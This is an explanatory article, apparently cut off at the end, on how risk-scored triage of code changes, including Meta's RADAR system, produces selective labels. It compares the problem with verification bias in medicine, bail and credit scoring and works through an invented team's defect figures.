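# Selective labels and feedback loops in code review triage

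## How a risk score decides which code changes a person reads

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change to software before it takes effect. The work is slow and takes skill, and AI tools now produce code faster than people can read it, so some companies have begun to ration review. A statistical model estimates how likely each change is to cause harm, people read the changes that score high, and the rest go into the product unread. The company later uses the faults it finds to check the model and train the next one. It finds them mostly in the changes people read, so they are a doubtful guide to the changes nobody read.

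### What review is for, and why it runs short

A *change* is one proposed edit to the code, called a pull request on GitHub and a diff at Meta. The author submits the change to a review tool, automated tests run on it, and one or more colleagues read the altered lines, comment and ask for revisions until someone approves. The author then merges the change into the shared codebase, which Meta calls "landing" it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, which had a trained moderator, a checklist and a meeting. Review today is less formal, and colleagues do it through a web page when it suits them. Review also spreads knowledge of the code and trains junior programmers, but the purpose that matters for rationing review is finding defects. A *defect* is a fault in a change,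 whether or not anyone finds it.

At Meta, the amount of code in each change that a person lands rose 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes over 80% of that growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a second company, a mid-sized software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through, its technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. The volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its size, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human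 comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment. The firm paid for AI tools without spending limits, so these effects may well be smaller at other firms.

Evidence from open-source projects is similar but noisier. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61.38% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, though a maintainer may read a change without leaving a record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter in AI research repositories. AI-written ones typically received formal human review less often than the others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may be causing it.

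### From submission to merge at Meta

Most of this reduction in human review was unplanned, but *triage* reduces it deliberately. Triage is the automated step that either sends a submitted change to a person or lets it merge without human review. It uses a *risk score*, a model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause harm, and a *threshold*, the score at which the decision switches from merging to review. Changes that triage sends to human review are *flagged*, and the rest are *unflagged*.

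Meta runs such a system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Adams and colleagues describe it as a funnel. For most kinds of change, it has several stages, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them, because it applies different rules to different authors. Some bot changes come from codemods, which are scripted edits across many files, such as moving every caller of an old interface to a new one. If the script is deterministic, people review and approve it once, and its changes then merge without being scored or individually read. If a language model writes the edits, each change must pass the later stages on its own. Meta also has a coding agent called RACER, which works from runbooks, stored prompts for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. A runbook needs a clean track record to qualify, and the number of changes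 it can land each day is capped.

To qualify, a human author must belong to an on-call rotation, the group of engineers who respond to failures in a service, and interns must have been employed for at least 60 days. The change must be finished, and its automated tests must be in an acceptable state.

Fixed rules then exclude open-source code from automation, along with code under the controls of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting. RADAR also rejects human-written changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. It evaluates the remaining changes using the risk score and a language model that reads the code.

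| Author of the change | Default score threshold | Language-model review | If the change passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | Merges under the blanket approval |
| AI-written codemod | Safest 20% (P20) | Yes | Merges after a delay |
| RACER runbook, ordinary | Safest 20% (P20) | Yes | Merges after a delay |
| RACER runbook, on the allowlist | Safest 50% (P50) | Yes | Merges after a delay |
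| Human | Safest 5% (P5) | Yes | Author may merge at once |

The language-model reviewer, which Meta calls Automated Code Review, classifies every edit in a change as safe or as a risk signal. Formatting, dead-code removal and added tests count as safe. A logic error, a security hole or a large structural alteration counts as a risk signal, and one signal sends the change to a person. A change passes only if every edit is safe and the model rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

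An approved bot change then waits for a set delay, during which a person can still reject it. An engineer whose change passes can merge it immediately, but a colleague is expected to read it afterwards. A second, stricter check can remove that requirement too. At Meta, "merged without human review" can therefore mean either that someone reads the change after it merges or that nobody ever does.

Adams and colleagues report that the software RADAR had assessed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, about 62%. On its busiest days it handled 25,000. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at the company submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Adams and colleagues also report lower revert and incident rates for RADAR's changes than for other changes, but RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe.

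### The score and its thresholds

RADAR uses the Diff Risk Score, which Meta had built earlier to loosen its code freezes. These were periods, such as the holiday shopping week, when some teams forbade nearly all changes for fear of an outage. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) defines the score as a prediction of how likely a change is to cause a production incident, and counts 19 uses for the company's risk tools.

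The current model is a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's own language model. In the tuning described in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), each training example contains a past change's title, test plan and edited code, followed by a 1 if the change caused a severe incident or a 0 if it did not. The model learns to predict that digit. A new change's risk score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model assigns to "1".

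A raw risk score means little by itself, so RADAR ranks changes by score. P5 admits the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20% and P50 the lowest 50%. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers found such cut-offs for code freezes by running the model over three to six months of changes and looking for the score with the desired fraction of changes above it.

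A percentile threshold determines how many changes people will read, but not how risky the unread ones are. If every change at the company became twice as risky overnight, a freshly computed P20 would still pass the safest fifth. The score also matters more in some parts of Meta than in others, because each organisation can set its own thresholds. One has set its threshold for bots so loosely that the language-model reviewer does nearly all the filtering.

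Abreu and colleagues tested risk scores on changes from July to October 2023. The 10% of changes that the best model scored as riskiest included 42.3% of those that went on to cause severe incidents, whereas a random 10% would have included about 10% of them. That is a large improvement on chance, but more than half of the incident-causing changes still fell outside the riskiest 10%.

Meta uses the score to add reviewers to the riskiest changes as well as to remove them from the least risky. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. The design combined an extra reviewer who had recent experience of the code with a warning, which the change's author could override, before an unresolved risky change landed. Reviewers and authors exchanged more comments and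 made more revisions.

### Where labels enter

A model of this kind learns from *labels*, the recorded outcomes that stand for "defective" or "clean" when engineers train or test it. Meta's labels come from its incident process. After an outage, engineers must find and record the trigger, and if it was a change, the company links that change to the outage. Abreu and colleagues trained on 855,282 changes from January 2022 to May 2023, with 1,981 severe incidents among them, a rate of 0.23%. A model could score well on such data by outputting 0 for every change, so they resampled the training set to five clean examples for each incident and left the test data at its natural rate.

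They also argue that their labels are better than those in most defect prediction research, where authors usually guess which change caused a bug by working backwards from its fix. At Meta, an expert makes the link by hand. This care applies only to the 1s, because a change gets a 0 whenever nobody has linked it to a severe incident.

Amazon's streaming service builds its labels in much the same way. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) started with 377 reports on incidents caused by code changes. Each report was supposed to name the code responsible, but the reports followed no common format, so the study used a language model to extract the references to code. It then discarded uncertain links, which left 149 risky changes to learn from.

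Labels also affect the score as inputs to the model. Meta's earlier model, a logistic regression, included a flag for whether an incident-causing change had previously touched any of the same files. Mockus and colleagues found this flag to be the strongest predictor by a wide margin. A recorded incident in a file therefore raises the score of later changes to that file, even before anyone refits the model.

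Engineers do refit the model on newer labels, which is called *retraining*. Abreu and colleagues warn that models may need periodic retraining because their performance may degrade as software development changes. Mockus and colleagues fitted candidate models on a year of history and tested them on six separate months of more recent data, and Meta used a similar procedure to update the production model regularly. A team can also keep the same model and adjust the threshold, as RADAR's operators do when they monitor the funnel. Meta's 2025 account describes a "learning loop" that also includes comments from engineers who disagree with a score.

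This process forms a loop. A team trains the score on past outcomes, and the score helps decide which changes people read. What people find in those changes becomes part of the record the team uses to evaluate the score and train the next version. How much these findings contribute to the record depends on the team. Meta trains on incidents, while another team might also count the defects its reviewers catch.

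### An invented team

No real team knows exactly how many of its changes are defective, so this example uses a hypothetical team for which the number is given. The team merges 10,000 changes a month, of which 500 are defective when submitted. Triage flags 1,000 changes for review, including 300 of the defective ones. Reviewers find 80% of the defects in the changes they read, and the authors fix those before merging. The remaining defects reach production.

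| | Flagged | Unflagged | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Defective | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Share defective | 30% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Defects that reviewers find | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Defects that reach production | 60 | 200 | 260 |

Of the defects that reach production, the team traces 15% back to the responsible change within 90 days. That makes 39 of the 260.

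The figures are invented but plausible. At Prime Video, about 5% of production changes lead to an incident report. Liu and colleagues put the rate of outage-causing changes at Meta at only about two in a thousand, but many defects never cause an outage. The invented score catches 60% of defects by flagging 10% of changes, the same ratio that Adams and colleagues use to illustrate the Diff Risk Score. The reviewers' 80% catch rate is probably too high, since it is the top of the range that Fagan reported for formal inspections, and few teams now review that rigorously. The 15% has no source.

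The team never sees the table. It knows that it flagged 1,000 changes and that reviewers found 240 defects in them. Three months later, it also has 39 traced production failures. What can it learn from those records about the 9,000 changes nobody read?

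## What selective labels are

Triage flags 300 of the 500 defects, or 60%, but the simplest way for the team to judge it would suggest 89%. That method pools the 240 defects found in review with the 39 traced failures. Of the 39, 30 came from unflagged changes and 9 came from flagged changes whose defects the reviewers had missed. Triage had therefore flagged 249 of the 279 known defects, which is 89%.

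All 279 defects are real and the arithmetic is right, but the team knows of 83% of the defects in flagged changes (249 of 300) and only 15% of those in unflagged changes (30 of 200). The pooled figure would be correct only if those two percentages were equal. The imbalance also makes a flagged change look about 75 times as likely to be defective as an unflagged one, although the true ratio is between 13 and 14. A manager who trusted these records would think that triage misses one defect in nine, when it actually misses two in five.

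Medical researchers make the same mistake when they check positive and negative test results in different ways. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a study of a quick bedside test for elbow fractures. The study's researchers planned to X-ray patients with a positive result and telephone the others after 7 to 10 days. They calculated the published accuracy figures as if the X-ray and the phone call were equivalent. But 181 patients with negative results had an X-ray despite the plan, and de Groot and colleagues used them to recalculate how reliably a negative result ruled out a fracture. The new figure was below the 97% that the test needed to reach. The invented team's reviews correspond to the X-rays, and its incident tracing corresponds to the phone calls.

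### The definition

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe the problem in a notation that fits code as well as it fits courts and banks:

- *X* stands for the features that the model receives, such as the text of the edit, its size and the files it touches.
- *U* stands for relevant information that the model does not receive, such as an author's private doubts about the change.
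- *D* is the routing decision: 1 if triage flags the change, 0 if it does not.
- *Y* is the truth: 1 if the change is defective, 0 if it is clean.

The team observes *Y* only when *D* = 1. Labels are *selective* when they exist, or can be trusted, only for cases that an earlier decision selected. For now, suppose review is perfect, so every flagged change gets its true label. Real reviewers miss problems, and authors revise changes before merging in response to what reviewers find.

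When *D* = 0, Chen and colleagues record the label as "not a number", so it can't be mistaken for a zero. Software teams may be less careful. In Meta's training data, a change that nobody has linked to a severe incident has the same 0 as one that someone read closely and found clean.

The team wants to know P(*Y*=1 | *X*), the share of defective changes among all changes with features *X*. A model trained on reviewed changes instead estimates P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *D*=1), the share among those that triage flagged. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe this as a change of question, from whether a case is bad to whether it is bad given that somebody already suspected it.

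The two quantities are connected by a basic rule of probability:

P(*Y*=1 | *X*) = P(*D*=1 | *X*) × P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *D*=1) + P(*D*=0 | *X*) × P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *D*=0)

The overall risk is an average of the risk among flagged changes and the risk among unflagged ones, weighted by how many there are of each. If the invented team ignores features and takes all its changes together, this is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 2.2% = 5%. Rearranging the terms gives the error that the team makes by using the flagged rate for everything:

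P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *D*=1) − P(*Y*=1 | *X*) = P(*D*=0 | *X*) × [P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *D*=1) − P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *D*=0)]

Here the error is 0.90 × 27.8, or 25 percentage points. The error would be zero if triage flagged every change with features *X*, or if the flagged and unflagged changes with those features were equally risky.

The invented team cannot calculate this error from its reviewed changes, because the last term is the defect rate among changes that nobody read. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) notes that all untested patients might have the disease, or none of them. The team can narrow the range slightly because it has traced 30 defects to unflagged changes, so the true number is between 30 and 9,000. If flagged changes contained only the 249 known defects, triage might be flagging anything from 3% to 89% of defects,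 with the headline figure at the top of that range.

Outside knowledge narrows this range. Balachandar and colleagues estimated breast cancer risk for 54,746 British women, about half of whom had a mammogram in the ten years of the study, and they required the model's average risk to match the 2% implied by published cancer statistics. If a software team knew that its code had 500 defects in total, it could do the same and conclude that at least 249 of them, about half, were in changes that triage flagged. But nobody publishes the defect rate of a particular codebase the way health agencies publish cancer rates.

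Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix the problem. Chen and colleagues show that as the sample grows, a model's measured error on labelled cases approaches its error among selected cases, which generally differs from its error among all cases. Even a team with ten million changes could therefore get a very precise but wrong estimate of the model's error among all changes.

### What the team can recover

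How far the team can repair this depends on how the routing decision comes about.

Suppose triage depends only on recorded features and chance, with a 90% chance of review for high-scored changes and a 5% chance for low-scored ones. Among changes with the same features, the reviewed ones are then a random sample. Their defect rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate for all changes with those features, and P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *D*=1) equals P(*Y*=1 | *X*). *Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every kind of change has some chance of review, P(*D*=1 | *X*) > 0. With overlap and no hidden influence on the routing, the team can estimate the risk of every kind of change, then average those risks, weighted by how common each kind is, to get the overall defect rate.

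*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors scan 500 patients for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying the biopsy results to everyone with the same scan result gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones, so the scan detected about 67 of 117, or 57%. This correction, which Begg and Greenes devised, assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy.

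The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few patients. It would be 77% if 2 of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, and 87% if only 1 had. Cronin and Vickers object that a sound method's result should not change so much because of one patient in 500. Overlap makes an estimate possible, but the estimate may be too unreliable to use when few low-scored cases get checked.

A fixed threshold leaves no overlap. Every change that scores above it goes to review and every change below it merges, so P(*D*=1 | *X*) is either 1 or 0. Cronin and Vickers note that prostate cancer screening can work in nearly this way. When doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a set level, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, they learn little about cancer in men below it. If the routing uses only recorded features, a model can be exactly right about changes above the threshold,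 but P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *D*=1) is undefined below it because no change with those features has *D* = 1.

The model will still score such changes, by extrapolating from the reviewed ones. For example, if triage flags only large changes, and the defect rate among these falls steadily as the edits get smaller, a model might extend that trend and give one-line edits a very low risk score. If one-line edits to a configuration file are in fact dangerous, the reviewed changes won't show it, because they include no edits that small.

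De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard corrections can fail even when there is no hidden information. Those corrections typically weight each labelled case by 1/P(*D*=1 | *X*), so a change with a one-in-twenty chance of review counts as twenty similar changes. They fail when the chance is zero, because there are no labelled cases to weight. In their example from New Hampshire, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Recording more about such defendants would not help, because the courts never release any of them and so never observe the outcome.

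They propose to fill the gap by using experts' predictions as labels in cases where experts nearly always make the same decision. They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learn the outcome only of calls they choose to investigate. In one test, they altered the data so that staff investigated only the calls most certain to be selected and every other call was harmless. A model trained on the investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on the investigated calls did not reveal the problem. With the real data, adding the expert labels made almost no difference to measured performance, probably because there were few calls that staff nearly always dismissed. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

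The remedy works poorly for code triage. Agreement among experienced hotline staff is some evidence that they are right. But a threshold always gives the same decision for the same score, however inaccurate the score is, so its consistency is not evidence that its decisions are right. Using those decisions as labels would mean assuming that the unflagged changes are clean.

The hardest situation is when unrecorded information affects the routing. Suppose 1,000 changes look identical to the model, 50 of them are defective, and authors can ask for a review when they feel unsure. They feel unsure about 80% of the defective changes and 10% of the clean ones.

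| | Author asks for review | Author does not ask | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Share defective | 30% | 1.2% | 5% |

Any of these changes might go to review, so there is overlap. The defect rate among the reviewed changes is still six times the true rate, and a correction that uses only recorded features would apply that 30% to the other 865. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, derive the general rule from Bayes' theorem. Selection multiplies the odds of a hidden fault by the chance of being checked with the fault divided by the chance of being checked without it. In the table this ratio is 0.80/0.10, so the odds rise eightfold, from 50:950 to 40:95. Among the unreviewed changes, the odds fall because they are multiplied by 0.20/0.90.

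Schubert and colleagues found that training on selectively labeled cases can make a model rank other cases worse than chance. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) whether a patient would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination. Given one examined patient with the outcome and one without, the models ranked the pair correctly 74% to 77% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Among patients who had not been examined, the figure was 38% to 48%. Their explanation is that doctors examine a patient with a normal-looking ECG only when something else worries them, such as the symptoms. Normal-looking ECGs are therefore associated with disease among examined patients, and the models learn that association. In code review, the equivalent would be a small, routine-looking change that gets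 a reviewer only because its author was nervous about it.

Untested patients have no artery diagnosis, so the study had to use serious heart events within 30 days instead. That substitution may explain some of the drop. But models trained on the kinds of heart attack that an ECG shows clearly still scored 68% to 71%, so the substitution is unlikely to explain all of it.

When hidden information affects the routing, the team can generally recover only a range for the true risk unless it has help from outside the data. Chen and colleagues look for that help in settings where several decision-makers with different standards receive similar cases more or less at random. For example, one judge might have released a defendant whom another detained. Even then, they need a further strong assumption to determine the exact risk.

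A team can find out whether it has overlap by reading its own routing rules. It is much harder to establish whether hidden information played a part. The team can't use the available records to test the assumption that it played none, because hidden information is by definition missing from them, as de Groot and colleagues point out about medical studies.

Automated triage has an advantage over judges and doctors because a program makes the decision, so a team can log every input to it. Nobody can log a judge's impression of a defendant. But a logged input is still hidden information in the sense of *U* if the analysis omits it, as would happen if Meta's engineers left out the language-model reviewer's verdict. People also add hidden information when they intervene, for instance by rejecting a bot's change during the delay before it merges. Apart from such interventions, code triage with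 a hard cut-off has less hidden information than a courtroom, but also less overlap.

### Noise and delay

Labels can be wrong or missing for reasons unrelated to selection. Suppose the invented team learned of a random 80% of all its defects, whether triage had flagged them or not. It would know of 240 defects in flagged changes and 160 in unflagged ones, so 60% of the known defects would be in flagged changes, which is the true share. Random *label noise* of this kind makes the team underestimate its total number of defects and gives a model less to learn from, but it does not make triage look better than it is.

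The team's unflagged changes have a recorded defect rate of 0.3%, which could mean that the score works well or that nobody checked them for defects. It may be impossible to tell which from the records alone. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, a review of medical models, makes the same point about differences between groups of patients, which can come from biased labels or from a real difference in health.

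Some labels are just late. A defect may take months to cause a failure, so a team that judges last week's changes today will miss it. Waiting solves this problem completely if the outcome eventually becomes known for every case. Suppose the invented team waits longer than 90 days and traces 30% of its production defects, twice as many as before. It now knows of 318 defects, 258 of them in flagged changes, so triage appears to catch 81%. That is closer to the true figure of 60%, but the team would reach 60% only by tracing every defect that reached production, and many never cause a failure that anybody investigates.

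### Courts, clinics and banks

The name comes from research on bail. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) asked whether a model could predict better than judges which defendants would fail to return to court. The records contained that outcome only for defendants whom judges had released, and the judges had relied partly on information that was not in the records. The paper proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences between lenient and strict judges to get around this problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) described the core of the problem as a kind of circularity, in which people have to evaluate a new way of making decisions using data that the old way produced.

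Medical statisticians had studied the same problem for decades. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978, and Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. They call it *verification bias*, because doctors verify some test results and not others. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a survey of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised. It also cites a later survey of 112 studies in major journals, in which 54% had the bias.

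Economists encountered this problem in data on work and pay. Surveys can record wages only for people who have jobs, and people decide whether to take a job partly based on the wage they could get. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the bias as a mistake in specifying the statistical model, offered a simple way to correct it, and applied the method to women's labour supply. His method allows for hidden influences on selection, but Balachandar and colleagues show that it is a special case of their own model in which those influences follow a normal distribution. They also note that without further constraints, only assumptions about mathematical form support the estimates, and that this support is weak.

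Banks find out whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) defines *reject inference* as techniques that address this by assigning labels to rejected applicants. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that a simple one, called augmentation, assumes an applicant's chance of default does not depend on whether the bank accepted the application. That assumption fails if loan officers knew something that the bank did not record. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues developed a new reject inference method but still concluded that the approach offers only modest improvements to credit models. They saw more promise in correcting how banks evaluate the models. If software is similar, a team would do better to get an unbiased measurement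 of how well its score works before trying to train a better one.

These fields differ in which side of the decision they can observe. Judges and banks see outcomes for the people they thought safe. Code triage produces labels for the changes it scored as risky, as medical testing does for patients who seem likely to be ill and the Allegheny hotline does for worrying calls. Which side a field observes determines which mistakes stay hidden. A court may well find out that a judge released someone dangerous, but nobody learns that a jailed person was harmless. In code triage, a reviewer who reads a flagged change and finds nothing wrong has documented a false alarm, while a defective change that merges unread goes unrecorded until something breaks and an engineer works out why.

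The direction also determines whether the figures are too high or too low. If judges have any skill, the defendants they release are safer than average, and the recorded rate of missed court dates is lower than it would be if everyone went free. Flagged changes are riskier than average, so their defect rate overstates the risk of code in general. For the invented team, the two rates are 30% and 5%. The share of defects that triage seems to miss, however, is too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with positive results get the definitive test, a study finds too few missed cases and overestimates the share of disease detected by the test being studied. The team's 89% is too high for the same reason.

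In code review, unlike in bail decisions, a missing label can still be collected later. A detained defendant has no chance to skip court, so no later investigation can discover whether they would have. An unflagged change is either defective or not, and its text is still in the repository, so someone could review it later if the team were willing to spend the time.

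## Why review findings and production incidents give different pictures of risk

The invented team's reviewers found 240 defects in a month, all of them in flagged changes, which suggests that triage misses nothing. But only 9 of the 39 production failures that the team traced came from flagged changes, which would mean that triage misses more than three-quarters of what goes wrong. The true figure is 40% of defects. The two records disagree partly because people look for defects in different places and at different times. Review also reduces the number of failures from flagged changes, because it removes defects before they can cause one.

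### The labels a team can collect

| Label | Who has to look | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finding | A reviewer | Before the merge | Defects the reviewer overlooks, and all defects in unflagged changes |
| Rejection | A reviewer who refuses the change | Before the merge | Defects that the author fixes, or that lead the author to withdraw the change |
| Revert | Someone who notices trouble and undoes the change | After the merge | Faults that nobody notices, or that engineers repair with a new change |
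| Traced incident | Someone who notices a failure, and an engineer who finds its cause | After the failure and the investigation | Faults that cause no recorded incident |
| Bug fix traced back to a change | Someone who notices a fault, and someone who repairs it | After the repair | Faults that nobody repairs, or that the tracing links to the wrong change |

Review findings arrive before production incidents, but only for changes that somebody reads. In *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Song, Minku and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier experiments for assuming that nobody would inspect a change after a model had flagged it, so that every label arrived late. In practice, developers would label flagged changes almost at once, and only the rest would have to wait. Those changes are usually given a *waiting time*, and if nobody finds a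 defect within it, the training data record the change as clean. If a defect turns up later, the change enters the data again as defective, but by then the model has learned from the wrong label.

Song and colleagues used a 15-day wait, which earlier work had found to be a good compromise. A shorter wait causes more defective changes to be labeled clean, and a longer one makes the model slower to learn about recent code. For the invented team, a 15-day wait would result in at least 170 of the 200 defective unflagged changes being labeled clean, since the team traces only 30 of them even in 90 days.

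Song and colleagues also assume that developers may overlook a defect but will rarely confirm one that isn't there. This is reasonable for confirmed defects but less so for review comments in general, because a reviewer may only be asking for a clearer variable name. Somebody therefore has to decide which comments count as defects.

A reviewer's finding describes a version of the change that may never merge. If a reviewer finds a defect in the first version and the author fixes it in the third, the submitted code was defective but the merged code may be clean. An incident is evidence about the merged code, so a team that attaches both labels to "the change" is mixing two different measurements.

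Rejections are easy to count because the review tool records them, but they don't reliably indicate defects. A reviewer may reject a change over its design, and will often approve a defective change once the author has repaired it. In Meta's trial of an extra reviewer for risky changes, authors who got the extra reviewer abandoned 13% more changes. The number of rejections did not change detectably, so counting only rejections would have missed the effect. Paraspatki and colleagues think that reviewers' comments led authors to withdraw changes without a formal rejection.

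To *revert* a change is to undo it after it has merged. Engineers can revert a change that nobody reviewed, so reverts can also reveal defects in unflagged changes. But reverts are an imperfect sign of a defect. Adams and colleagues note that engineers revert some changes only as a precaution. Engineers also fix some regressions, which are faults in something that used to work, without declaring an incident. If they fix one with a new change, there may be no revert or incident recorded for the faulty change.

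A *traced incident* requires a failure serious enough for somebody to investigate. Engineers at Meta record the trigger of every outage, but Mockus and colleagues note that some triggers are not code, such as a network problem or an unexpected surge of traffic. When code is responsible, one outage may have several triggering changes, and one change may trigger several outages, so the number of outages can differ from the number of defective changes. Adams and colleagues point out that engineers can also blame the wrong change when several land close together.

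Teams and researchers without such records often work backwards from bug fixes. The standard method is the *SZZ algorithm*, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It identifies changes that fix bugs, takes the lines that each fix altered or deleted, searches the version history for the change that last touched those lines, and labels that change "defective". The basic method cannot trace a fix that only adds lines, such as one that adds a missing safety check.

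Mockus and colleagues warn that these links can be extremely inaccurate, with large effects on the models trained on them. Song and colleagues tested part of the process by asking two pairs of experienced programmers to sort 100 changes from each of 14 open-source projects into bug fixes and other changes. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was about 0.66 between the SZZ-based tool and the programmers, and 0.72 between the two pairs, so the tool agreed with the programmers nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The test did not cover tracing a fix back to its cause, which someone outside the project could hardly have judged.

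Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues (2026), in *KG-Commit*, give an example where that second step would probably fail. A programmer moves a file, but another file still refers to the old location, so the program no longer builds. The natural repair is to correct the reference in the second file. SZZ would then label the change that originally added the reference as the cause, although the reference was correct at the time, and the move that caused the fault would still be labelled clean. Hesamolhokama and colleagues use the example to argue that a model should take the whole project into account. Their model still learns from SZZ-based labels, and they acknowledge that these may contain incorrect or missing links.

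### How review changes the incident record

Selective labels remain a problem for reverts, incidents and traced fixes, even though these can exist for a change that nobody reviewed, because review alters the outcomes of flagged changes. When reviewers find a defect, the author fixes or withdraws the change, and the defect never causes an incident. The incident record for flagged changes therefore reflects both their original risk and the reviewers' work.

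For the invented team, the effect is large:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share defective when submitted | 30% | 2.2% | 13.5 |
| Share in which reviewers find a defect | 24% | 0% | None can be calculated |
| Share with a traced incident, if reviewers catch 80% of defects | 0.9% | 0.33% | 2.7 |
| Share with a traced incident, if reviewers catch 95% of defects | 0.23% | 0.33% | 0.7 |

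In the last row, only 15 of the 300 defects in flagged changes get past the reviewers, and the team traces two or three of them. Flagged changes now look safer than unflagged ones, although they were 13.5 times as likely to be defective at submission.

In general, let *c* be the share of defects that reviewers catch in flagged changes, and *t* the share of production defects that the team traces. The incident rate is 30% × (1 − *c*) × *t* for flagged changes and 2.2% × *t* for unflagged ones. The ratio of the first to the second is about 13.5 × (1 − *c*). The two groups look equally risky when reviewers catch about 93% of defects, and flagged changes look safer when reviewers catch more than that.

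The tracing rate *t* cancels out of the ratio, so better tracing alone doesn't help. If the team traced every production defect, it would find 60 in flagged changes (6%) and 200 in unflagged ones (2.2%), and the ratio would still be 2.7. To recover the true ratio, the team would also have to add back the 240 defects that reviewers removed. Adding them back while tracing only 15% of production defects overstates the ratio, which is how the team arrived at its figure of 89%.

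This calculation assumes that engineers trace defects equally well in both groups, which might not be true. An engineer looking for the cause of an outage could start with the highest-scoring changes, which would raise the recorded rate for flagged changes.

To triage changes, the team needs to know the value of reviewing each one, which is the difference between what happens if somebody reviews it and what happens if it merges unread. The team can't measure this directly because it only ever sees one of the two outcomes, but the invented figures show both. A thousand reviews of flagged changes prevent 240 defects from reaching production. If reviewers were equally good at catching defects in unflagged changes, a thousand reviews of those would prevent about 18. If a manager looked only at the incident rates in the last row of the table and stopped the review of flagged changes, the number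 of defects reaching production from them would rise from 15 a month to 300.

Meta's incident labels have this problem too. People at Meta typically review a change before it goes into production, so a label of 1 means the change caused a severe incident despite whatever review it had received. If every change got the same quality of review, the ranking of changes by risk might stay the same. But people tend to give more attention to changes that worry them. In Mockus and colleagues' model for code freezes, the number of reviewers was one of the three most important predictors of an outage. They suggest that a change with many reviewers may need expertise from several areas. The finding doesn't show that adding reviewers causes outages.

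The code freezes altered outcomes more drastically. During the 2023 winter freeze, Meta's model held back 16% of changes, and authors landed about a third of those after giving a reason. The rest could not cause an outage during the freeze, however risky they were, so their outage record cannot be used to judge whether the model was right about them. Outages fell by 52% from the previous year while the number of landed changes rose by 42%. That is encouraging, but other things also changed between the two years, and the comparison cannot isolate the model's effect.

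### Prediction and treatment in medicine

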